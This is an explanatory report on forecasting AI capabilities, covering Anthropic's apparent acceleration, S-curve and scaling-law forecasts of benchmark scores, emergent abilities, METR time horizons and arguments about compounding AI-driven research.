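Part of the acceleration may come from Mythos, a line of larger models that Anthropic introduced in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that a much bigger training run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. According to Rodriguez, Ord finds that after allowing for such a jump, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. dprkay's chart also includes a jump at Mythos, but its slope afterwards is 1.63 times the earlier one. There are so few models after the jump that it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the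 jump and how much from faster progress.

Ord's argument doesn't have to contradict METR's finding about compute. Compute can grow steadily over several years and still arrive in large steps, one of which came just after October 2025. Defenders have to deal with the extra capability whether it came from a jump or from faster growth. But a forecaster who mistakes a jump for faster growth will expect the same gain again next year.

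Rodriguez also reports a reply to Ord from Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher. Shlegeris says the test scores were the only part of METR's analysis that Anthropic did not remove, and were not METR's main reason for its conclusion. He may be right, but outsiders cannot check.

### Whether Anthropic was catching up

An acceleration depends as much on the earlier rate as on the later one. METR acknowledges that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast. When it included models from other companies, the estimated acceleration fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its models were less well tuned to the tests than its rivals'. Outsiders can partly check METR's result with public data. According to Rodriguez, the economist Karthik Tadepalli tried this expecting to cast doubt on the result,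 but came away convinced. Others can repeat his work.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist offers a specific version of the catching-up argument. The best ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models. Looking at each company separately, nostalgebraist finds this acceleration at OpenAI but no sign of it at Anthropic, whose models began to improve about twice as fast only in late 2025. The frontier is not moving at four times its original rate, which one might expect if AI help had added a second doubling to the one from reinforcement learning. Perhaps large-scale reinforcement learning reached Anthropic a year later than it reached OpenAI.

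This explanation accounts for the size and suddenness of Anthropic's change without needing hidden evidence. It would also explain why the acceleration looks smaller when METR includes other companies. It doesn't explain why METR, after seeing data on Anthropic's reinforcement learning, still thought AI help was the main cause by October 2026. Both explanations could be partly right, since METR also thinks other causes were important at the start.

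Future scores should help decide between these explanations. If AI help is now the main cause, OpenAI's progress should also speed up a second time as its agents become more useful. If Anthropic was only catching up, both companies should keep improving at about their present rates. Outsiders can track this with the ordinary ECI, as nostalgebraist did.

The frontier can also speed up without any company doing so. Suppose one company's best model scores 150 and gains 15 points a year, and another's scores 140 and gains 25. The frontier rises by 15 points in the first year, until the second company catches up at 165, and by 25 points a year after that. The same can happen with revenue. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early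 2026. This was largely because Anthropic, growing tenfold a year, had become a larger share of the total, while OpenAI grew three- to fourfold. METR avoids this problem by comparing Anthropic with its own past, but its result applies only to that company.

### Tasks that are easy to grade

The AECI is built from tasks that a computer or another AI model can grade. METR warns that it may therefore exaggerate improvement on messier work, where people disagree about what counts as a good result. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, and finds that models complete far shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. The length of task that OpenAI's models could complete in the company's own work at an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly from June to October than people had predicted by extending METR's chart.

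A shorter task length doesn't show that progress is slow, because a company can start from a low level and still improve quickly. The slow growth at OpenAI is better evidence against a general acceleration, but it covers only a few months and a different company from the one METR studied. Naam notes that Anthropic has not published data of the same quality, so outsiders can't make the same comparison for Anthropic.

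Benchmarks can also understate progress, because a saturated benchmark cannot measure further gains. METR points out that AI's scores in mathematics have not accelerated much, even though AI is now solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

In early November, McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace within weeks. Later that month, Amodei wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to "in the near future", according to *Same Song, New Ticker* on the sceptical blog Tech Trenches. His judgement of where AI stands does not let outsiders check how fast it is improving. Data on Anthropic's everyday research tasks would do more to answer Naam, especially if the company reported each month, for the same kinds of work, how often its models succeed and how long a person would need.

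## Forecasting test scores in reasoning and coding

A general index such as the ECI shows how fast models are improving overall, but someone preparing for a particular danger needs to know when models will acquire the relevant skill. For example, a bank that wants to replace its old software before AI systems can break into it needs a forecast of AI hacking ability. Forecasters usually choose a test of the skill and predict when the best model will reach a given score.

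### Fitting an S-shaped curve

A good test for forecasting is one that models can already do a little, but not well. The forecaster then chooses an input to predict from, such as training compute, release date or a summary of a model's scores on other tests.

Scores can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so forecasters usually fit the S-shaped curve that also underlies the ECI, σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)). The one-step form goes straight from the input to the score:

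score = σ(a × x + b)

Here x is the input, and a and b are numbers fitted to past scores. Suppose the best score on a coding test was 12% a year ago, 27% six months ago and 50% today. If x is the number of years since the first score, a = 2 and b = −2 fit all three scores. The curve predicts 73% in six months and 88% in a year. A straight line through the last two scores would also give 73% in six months, but it would give 96% in a year and an impossible 119% in 18 months.

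The two-step form predicts a model's general ability first and then works out the score from that:

ability = c × x + d

score = σ(m × ability + n)

Substituting the first line into the second gives an S-curve of the same shape as before, so any advantage must come from the data. Only the few models that were the best at their date can be used to estimate how fast the frontier is moving, but every model, however weak, helps to estimate how general ability translates into a test score.

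The forecaster then backtests the curve on later scores left out of the fit, as Epoch AI did with its eight curves. A forecast also needs an uncertainty interval, which forecasters often compute by bootstrapping. They draw thousands of random samples of models from the data, with repeats allowed, and refit the curve to each sample. The middle 95% of the resulting forecasts form the interval. It accounts for chance variation in which models exist, but not for the chance that developers will change how they train models.

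Near the top of the curve, dates are much less certain than scores. In the coding example, the best model should reach 90% in 13 months. If *a* turns out to be 1.6 from now on instead of 2, next year's score will be only 5 points lower, but the best model will take more than three months longer to reach 90%.

### From training loss to coding scores

Researchers first learned to predict a quantity that matters little in itself. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next word fragment in an enormous amount of text. Its loss measures how badly it does this: the lower the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next, the higher the loss. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the standard scaling law, which in simplified notation is

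loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters (the model's internal numbers) and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training text became. Researchers fit the other constants to past training runs. Training compute is proportional to N times D. If α and β are both 0.3, and the developer divides the compute well between a larger model and more text, ten times as much compute removes 29% of the loss above E.

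Even this fairly simple law has misled people. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that parameters should grow much faster than training text, so several developers trained their early models on too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the two should grow at the same rate. Later researchers traced the disagreement to details such as how to count parameters and how carefully to tune training settings.

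Lourie and colleagues tested how much this tuning matters. They fitted a law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and checked it on a model of 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, no law was visible. With 64 it was recognisable but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. The smallest of these models takes under an hour to train on a single chip, so many universities could afford such a search. But they warn that small errors add up when researchers extrapolate the loss to larger models.

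OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) went from predicting loss to predicting a skill. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted its final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models with at most one thousandth of the compute. The formula was

average of −log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

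where C is training compute and α and k are fitted. Suppose a small model solves each problem 10% of the time and k is 0.2. A thousand times as much compute would then raise the pass rate to about 56%.

OpenAI recorded its coding predictions before GPT-4 finished training, so they are better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards. But it left out the 15 hardest problems, and its fit needed problems that every small model could solve at least once in many attempts, because the logarithm of a zero pass rate is infinite. OpenAI sorted the remaining problems into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest. The method therefore worked for problems that small models could sometimes solve, but the problems they never solve matter more for anticipating surprises.

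### Predicting scores from other scores

Outsiders often can't use training compute to forecast test scores, because developers of frontier models have mostly stopped publishing it. The same amount of compute also produces better models at some companies than at others. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) replaces compute with a summary of a model's scores on ordinary tests.

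They collected the scores of 77 open models from 21 families on tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. A statistical method called principal component analysis finds the weighted average of the scores that best captures the differences between models. This average, known as PC-1, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three such averages accounted for about 97%. In simplified notation, their law is

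score on a new test = σ(β · S + α)

S = θ × log(C) + ν

S contains the model's three averages. β and α are the same for every family, but θ and ν differ because some families turn compute into ability more efficiently. Anyone who knows S can skip the second line and doesn't need to know the compute.

Ruan and colleagues used this method and data from models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict GPT-4's scores on two tests of AI agents, which act over many steps. The predictions were accurate, but the only strong models used to check them were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one test and GPT-4 on the other. Four months after publishing their formulas in May 2024, they ran a better check on 20 newer models, including the very large Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions held up well on the tasks they had chosen to illustrate the method.

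The method can show that a hard skill follows from easier ones, but it can't predict when a model will have that skill. Predicting the date requires forecasting S itself.

### Forecasts for the start of 2026

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) compared six ways of forecasting the best model's score. Each method started from either pre-training compute or release date and predicted the score directly, through PC-1, or through a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. As in chess, a model gains more points by beating a highly rated opponent.

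They backtested all six methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. They divided the models into four groups by release date and predicted each later group's scores from the groups before it. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) for frontier models, in percentage points.

| Route to the score | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
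| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date worked better than compute in both two-step routes. Pimpale and colleagues suspect that release date reflects improvements in training methods as well as growth in compute. They used the route through Elo for their forecasts because almost every public frontier model has an Elo rating, although PC-1 had done slightly better. The backtest contained few frontier models, and some of its test periods lasted only two months, so it can't show whether Elo or PC-1 is better and is weak evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

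They then forecast scores on three tests of agents. In SWE-bench Verified, the agent has to fix 500 real problems from open-source software projects. Cybench tests cybersecurity skills, and RE-Bench tests the engineering side of machine-learning research, on a scale where human experts score 1.

The researchers made two forecasts for each test, based on how much effort people would put into elicitation. The low-elicitation forecast used only results from their own simple harness, which gave each model a command line, Python and a file editor. The high-elicitation forecast also used the best results on public leaderboards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple harness and 62% with the best public one.

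| Test | January 2026, low elicitation | January 2026, high elicitation | Date for a strong score | 95% interval for that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast | 1.0 in December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

The dates in the table assume high elicitation, except for RE-Bench. With the simple harness, the forecast date for 90% on SWE-bench Verified is January 2028 instead of March 2026, almost two years later.

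The high forecast for SWE-bench Verified, 87% in January 2026, was fairly close. Anthropic reported a score about six points lower, 80.9%, for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The low forecast, which assumed a simple harness, was much further off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already scored 77.2% in September with little more than a command line and a file editor, 23 points above the low forecast for January.

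Apollo Research's summary of the work, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), says that some of the forecasters already thought their estimates were too conservative because the method ignored longer thinking. By late 2025, developers were training models to plan, check and retry by themselves, which earlier models had needed elaborate software to do. That would explain why the simple harness caught up.

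The other two forecasts are harder to judge. A Cybench score depends heavily on how many attempts the model gets at each task, so a fair comparison would need the same number of attempts. The RE-Bench interval covers almost eight years, so hardly any outcome could contradict it.

*Towards Tractable and High-Resolution Agent Capability Forecasting*, a research proposal, argues against any use of Elo for agents. People on Chatbot Arena mostly judge single answers, but an agent has to persist through many steps, use tools and deal with conflicting information. The paper proposes that researchers read records of agents at work, count each kind of failure and forecast how quickly it becomes rarer. This could show why scores rise as well as how fast, but the proposal has no results yet.

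### Why SWE-bench Verified is a poor yardstick

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified and said that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. The audit covered 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these had automatic checks that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Frontier models had also seen some of the problems during training. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

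About 82 problems, or 16% of the test, are flawed. For example, a check might require a detail that the problem description never mentions. If all 82 checks accept only the original programmers' solutions, a perfect programmer who had never seen those solutions would score about 84%. In that case, no model could have reached the forecast 87% without having memorized some of the answers.

Suppose another model solves only 90% of the sound problems but has memorized the original solution to half of the flawed ones. It would score about 83%, almost the same as the perfect programmer. Flawed checks lower scores and memorized solutions raise them, by amounts that depend on what text the developer happened to train on. So nobody can tell how much of the six-point gap between forecast and result came from the curve and how much from the test.

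Pimpale and colleagues assumed a ceiling of 100% for SWE-bench Verified. For RE-Bench they used 1.67, taken from its developers' estimates of the best achievable performance. An audit of SWE-bench Verified before the forecast could have given them a realistic ceiling for that benchmark too. Contamination is harder to correct, and the best protection is probably a private set of new problems that no developer can train on.

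### Sudden jumps

An S-curve can't predict future scores if every score so far is zero, so forecasters have a serious problem if skills appear without warning. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and concludes that nobody can predict such abilities just by extrapolating from smaller models.

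Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps usually come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has n steps, and the model gets each one right with probability p. If it receives credit only when every step is right, and the steps are independent, then

score = p^n

On a task with ten steps that must all be right, a model that gets each step right half the time scores 0.1%. At 70% per step it scores 3%, at 90% it scores 35%, and at 98% it scores 82%. As the model's accuracy per step improves steadily, its score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply.

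Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether apparent jumps in ability depend on how performance is measured, using arithmetic problems and models from the GPT-3 family. The jump disappeared when they gave credit for partly correct answers. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the small models did better than chance. Over 92% of the claims of emergence they examined on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, involved one of two all-or-nothing scores. They also made abilities seem to emerge in image models by choosing a strict enough score.

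Partial credit can reveal a skill long before a model completes the whole task. If a break-in takes ten steps, an attacker who gets nine of them right has still failed, so the score that matters to a hospital or bank is the strict one, which counts only complete successes. The danger can therefore arrive suddenly even though the underlying skill rose smoothly, but a forecaster who tracks the success rate of each step can see it coming.

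Some jumps remain even with gentler scoring. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, still found them on two standard tests, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, when they measured the probability the model assigned to the right answer. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, also concludes that some discontinuities persist. For instance, training runs that differ only in their random starting point sometimes fall into two distinct groups by score.

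Other jumps may have appeared because researchers had tested too few models. With five models spread over a huge range of compute, a steep but smooth curve can look like a jump. Ruan and colleagues used dozens of models on four tasks from the original claim and found smooth S-curves, which they could often predict from models that scored barely above chance.

### Detecting a skill early by fine-tuning

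If no current model can do a task at all, partial credit may not help. Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a particular task, can also give early warning. A model that fails a task when asked to do it may succeed after training on a few hundred examples. With more examples, even weaker models can learn the task.

They took saved versions of a small model from different points in its training and fine-tuned each one on varying numbers of examples. For each number, they fitted a line with a bend:

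score = s × max(T − L, 0) + g

L is the model's pre-training loss, g is the score from guessing, and T is the loss at which the skill appears. (A better model has a lower loss, so the score starts to rise once L falls below T.) They then fitted a second formula for how T depends on the number of examples, D:

T = k × (log D)^q + t

Extrapolating D down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt let them predict when a model would acquire the skill without fine-tuning.

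The researchers fitted the formulas to versions of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked the predictions on models with 7 and 13 billion. The method worked on all four tests, though the amount of warning varied. On MMLU and the school mathematics test GSM8K, it predicted the skill from models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed for the skill to appear. On the other two tests, it needed models trained with about half that compute.

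Pimpale and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute behind large training runs doubles about every nine months. At that rate, the largest lead Snell and colleagues found, 4.3 times the compute, would give about 19 months of warning, and the smallest, 1.9 times, about eight. The warning would be shorter if training methods also improved, because developers could then reach the same loss with less compute. Eight months would be enough to build a safeguard that takes six months, but far too little to develop an international standard.

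They also tried the method on APPS, a set of harder programming problems that the Llama 2 models almost never solved. They predicted that the skill would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The largest Llama 2 model had only 70 billion, so nobody could check the prediction without training a much larger model on the same data.

OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 covered a thousandfold increase in compute, but only for problems that small models could sometimes solve. Predicting a skill that no model has yet shown is much harder, so a forecast that reaches even two to four times further in compute is valuable. The method may work less well for agents that have to combine many skills. To forecast a dangerous skill, testers also have to train a model to perform it and then keep that model secure.

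### How often smooth trends hold

The successes so far could make test scores look more predictable than they are, because researchers tend to demonstrate a method on tasks where it works. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined all 46 tasks in an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) showed smooth, predictable improvement as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse in larger models, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, were very noisy or showed no trend.

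Small changes to an experiment could also change the result. On CommonsenseQA, one study found that scores rose and fell while another found a clean trend, but the two studies used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, a trend seemed to be missing only because the models were too similar to each other. Lourie and colleagues recommend that researchers check for a smooth trend in their own setting before relying on one. They accept that better techniques may make these laws more reliable. The 39% figure comes from a single set of experiments, so it isn't a general success rate for forecasts.

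Their finding is compatible with the better results of Ruan and Pimpale, whose methods learn from many models and many tests, so the quirks of individual tasks partly cancel out. Pimpale and colleagues cite earlier work that similarly could predict the average score on BIG-Bench but not the scores on individual tasks. A forecast of general coding ability therefore deserves more trust than a forecast of when models will be able to exploit one particular kind of software flaw, although defenders often need the second kind.

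### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

A forecast from training compute works only if a given amount of compute produces a predictable amount of skill. Reinforcement learning weakened that link because it can teach a model to solve problems without making it much better at predicting the next word. Pre-training loss may therefore no longer show what the model can do. Snell and colleagues acknowledge that models trained differently might have different skills at the same loss.

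Longer thinking causes a separate problem, because a single model can now have many scores, depending on how much computing power it uses. Results on ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract visual puzzles, show both this problem and a sudden jump in scores. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, the best general-purpose language models went from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 76%. With about 172 times as much computing power per puzzle, it scored 88%.

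OpenAI had trained o3 on the test's public practice puzzles, so not all of the leap came from better reasoning. Even so, any curve fitted to earlier models would have been badly wrong. Training compute can't explain the last 12 points, because the same model produced both scores. Fitting a separate curve to reasoning models, as Epoch AI did with its general index, works only once there are enough of them to fit.

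*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured the effect of longer thinking on seven benchmarks. Scores on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very hard academic questions) and TerminalBench (tasks for agents at a command line) kept rising well beyond the compute budgets developers usually report. Gains were smaller on some other benchmarks. According to the study, scores at a fixed budget may increasingly understate what models can do as they advance.

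A forecaster can include thinking in the S-curve by adding a term for it:

score = σ(a × x + w × log10(T) + b)

Here T is the number of tokens the model may use per task, and w is how much a tenfold increase helps. In the earlier coding example, a was 2 a year and the current score was 50%. If w is 0.5, ten times as many tokens would raise that score to 62%, the same gain as three months of progress in the models themselves.

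The formula is only a rough guide, because w differs between tests and shrinks once further thinking stops helping. T also covers several kinds of computation. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) distinguishes between extending one line of reasoning, producing many complete answers and choosing among them, and searching through partial solutions. These methods use computing power differently and fail in different ways, so a computing budget is of little use in a forecast unless the forecaster also says how the model will use it.

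Attackers and businesses budget in money rather than tokens, and token prices tend to fall. If prices fell tenfold in a year, the coding forecast would still be 88% for a fixed number of tokens, but 92% for a fixed amount of money. A forecast for a bank should therefore use what a criminal could afford to spend, at the token prices expected on the date being forecast.

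## Forecasting how long a task AI agents can plan and finish

A score on short test problems doesn't show whether an AI agent could run a cyberattack or a research project on its own, because such work takes days and hundreds of steps. Forecasters therefore also try to predict how long a task an agent can finish.

### Planning and recovering from errors

Planning here means splitting a long task into steps, carrying them out and recovering from errors. For example, an agent that moves a company's records to a new database has to decide what to copy first, notice halfway through that some dates are wrong, and fix them without damaging the other records.

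Suppose a task has 100 steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If any error ruins the task, the agent succeeds only 37% of the time. If it notices and fixes nine out of ten errors, it succeeds 90% of the time. Correcting those errors also increases the longest task it can finish half the time from 69 steps to 693, although its first attempt at each step is no more accurate.

According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), agents often have the skills for single steps but struggle to string many of them together. The research paper on this work, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), attributes the growth in the length of tasks agents can finish mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

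Computer scientists also use "planning" for a kind of puzzle. In PlanBench, a benchmark of such puzzles, a model must rearrange stacks of blocks using a few permitted moves, with all the rules given at the start. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) found in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* that OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview solved about 98% of the ordinary block puzzles, but only 53% when they disguised the names of the objects and moves. We can't infer much about current models from a result this old. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that an agent can recover when a real plan goes wrong, because nothing unexpected happens in these puzzles.

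### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people with the relevant expertise. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed at a given rate, usually 50% or 80%. Because the horizon is measured in human time, an agent with a one-hour horizon may take five minutes or all night to finish a one-hour task.

METR first timed people on software and research tasks. These came from two existing collections, HCAST and RE-Bench, and 66 new shorter tasks, and they ranged from one second to 16 hours. It then ran each model about eight times on each task, as Epoch AI's page *METR Time Horizons* explains, and fitted a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of task length. One way to write this curve is

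success = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^k)

Here, t is the time a person needs, H is the agent's 50% horizon, and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If H is 60 minutes and k is 1, the agent succeeds at 80% of 15-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore 15 minutes.

With a smaller k, the 80% horizon can be much further below the 50% horizon. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, which corresponds to a k of about 0.6. The 80% horizon was about the same as for older models, so Opus 4.5 had become better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable at short ones.

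Finally, METR plots the horizons on a logarithmic scale against release dates and draws a straight line through them. The slope of the line gives how long the horizon takes to double.

### The trend and its ceiling

These are some of METR's 50% horizons for leading models:

| Model | Release or announcement | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
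| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from the January 2026 version of METR's measurements, which used a revised set of tasks. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

METR originally found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it estimated that they had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and several organisations later estimated a doubling time of around four months.

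Part of the earlier rise in time horizons may have been easier to achieve than it looks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that every tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. He found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

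Outside that range, difficulty rose almost in line with the logarithm of human time. This supports using METR's scale for longer tasks, but the trend should start with models whose horizon had already passed 30 minutes. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew twelvefold in just under a year, with a doubling time of slightly under three and a half months. Growth therefore stayed fast after models had passed the easy stretch.

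Human times are also uncertain. METR averages the times of people's successful attempts, but some people fail, and METR has to estimate the time for tasks that nobody completes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), found that allowing for such problems changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that the horizons themselves were less certain. Accounting for failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way.

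If every horizon were off by the same factor of 2.3, the growth rate would not change, and a forecast date would move by about five months if horizons double every four months. However, ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks. If it had, its time estimates for long tasks would be too short, so recent horizons would be too low and real growth would be faster than measured.

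The most serious problem now is the shortage of very long tasks. To find the point at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. With few such tasks, a few lucky or unlucky runs can change the estimated horizon greatly. Suppose the ten longest tasks in a set each take people 16 hours, and k is 1. A model that completes five of them has a 16-hour horizon, one that completes seven has a 37-hour horizon, and one that completes nine has a 144-hour horizon.

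This was already happening with Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an estimate of 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every four months, the ends of that interval are more than fourteen months of progress apart. Cotra also notes that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses.

METR said in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, so it gave only "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview. In June it described its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. The longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues used in November should raise that limit, but timing people on them is slow and expensive. To measure month-long tasks, METR would need many of them and several people to spend a working month on each.

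### A forecast for a month of work

Suppose a company wants to know when an agent could complete a project that takes a skilled person one working month. With 2,000 working hours in a year, that is about 167 hours. The time until then is

doubling time × log2(target length / present horizon)

METR measured a 50% horizon of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, and that has to double 3.4 times to reach 167 hours. Naam reads the same model's 80% horizon off METR's chart as about 4 hours, which has to double 5.4 times to reach the same length.

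| Doubling time | One month of work at 50% success | One month of work at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 300 days (January 2027) | 480 days (July 2027) |
| 4 months | 410 days (May 2027) | 655 days (end of 2027) |
| 7 months | 720 days (March 2028) | 1,150 days (May 2029) |

The forecasts for 50% success are probably too late, because 16 hours is a lower bound. If the true horizon in March was 32 hours, each date should be one doubling time earlier. With a four-month doubling time, the forecast would move from May 2027 to the very end of 2026.

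Requiring 80% success delays the forecast by two doublings, or six to fourteen months, if both horizons grow at the same rate. If the 80% horizon grows more slowly, as it apparently did in the Opus 4.5 generation, the delay will be longer.

The relevant success rate depends on who is using the agent. Someone who can easily check whether a program works can run an agent with a 50% success rate four times and have a 94% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. A hospital that lets an agent change its patient records cannot keep trying, and even an 80% success rate would be far too low. Forecasts of misuse may therefore need the time horizon at a success rate of 50% or lower, while forecasts of useful work often need the horizon at a rate well above 80%.

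### If the doubling time changes

The doubling time may not stay constant. The next table shows how many months the 50% horizon would take to reach each length, starting from 16 hours and a doubling time of four months, if each doubling took either 10% less or 10% more time than the one before.

| Length of task | Constant | Each doubling 10% shorter | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
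| 1 working month | 14 | 12 | 15 |
| 1 working year | 28 | 21 | 38 |
| 40 working years | 49 | 29 | 89 |

The three forecasts are only three months apart for a one-month project, but five years apart for the work of an entire career. Small changes in the doubling time therefore matter little to a forecast for next year and a great deal to a claim about superintelligence.

Forecasters can easily read too much into one surprising model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an article written soon after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, considered what would happen if the model's jump in capability were the start of a faster trend. Anthropic's capability scores implied that progress had sped up 1.9-fold if the change began with Opus 4.5, but 4.3-fold if it began one model later, with Opus 4.6.

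The article used a value near the middle, a threefold acceleration, which would cut a three-month doubling time to one month. It converted Mythos Preview's score into a 50% horizon of 87 hours. Seven monthly doublings would then have raised the horizon to about 11,000 hours by the end of 2026, or more than five years of full-time work.

The article's author did not think this was likely and thought Mythos Preview was probably an outlier. Claude Opus 4.7, released days later, was back on the earlier trend. According to Naam, Benjamin Todd used Anthropic's index in November to estimate that the best models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate is uncertain too, but it is less than a hundredth of what the monthly trend would have predicted by then.

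### Cotra's argument for compounding

A change in pace would be easier to predict if it had a known cause that was getting stronger. In her November 2026 article, Cotra expects AI to speed up researchers more and more as it improves. They would then build better AI sooner, which would speed them up again. She thinks that if METR is right that Anthropic's pace has doubled, mostly because of AI, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

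A simple version of this argument measures progress in "old years", meaning the amount of progress that used to take a year. At twice the old pace, the next old year takes six months. Suppose each old year of progress doubles the pace again. The following one then takes three months, the next six weeks, and so on:

6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months

Any number of years' worth of progress at the old pace would fit within twelve months. In reality, something such as a shortage of chips would slow the process down first, but by then AI might be far more capable than people.

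The twelve-month figure depends on the assumption that one year of progress at the old pace is enough to double the pace. METR estimated that Anthropic made about as much progress between October 2025 and October 2026 as two years at the old pace would have produced. If doubling the pace takes that much progress, the same calculation gives 12 + 6 + 3 + … = 24 months.

The pace may also not have started compounding yet. If it had doubled once and then stayed level, we would expect the two straight trend lines METR found, with the steeper one starting in October 2025, so they are weak evidence that the pace is still rising.

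Cotra thinks AI's contribution is growing because easy ideas are running out faster while Anthropic's human workforce grows at roughly its old rate. AI therefore has to add more and more research labour to keep up the new pace.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that most of the small community worried about AI takeover still expect extreme dangers like this in a few years rather than a few months. Cotra herself says the debate needs far more concrete evidence.

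### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam accepts that AI already helps improve AI, but argues that this feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He wrote this in September, before METR published its findings on Anthropic.

Suppose AI helps researchers to make one extra unit of progress. The improved AI then helps them to make f more units, which lead to f² more, and so on. As long as f is below 1, the total is

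1 + f + f² + … = 1 / (1 − f)

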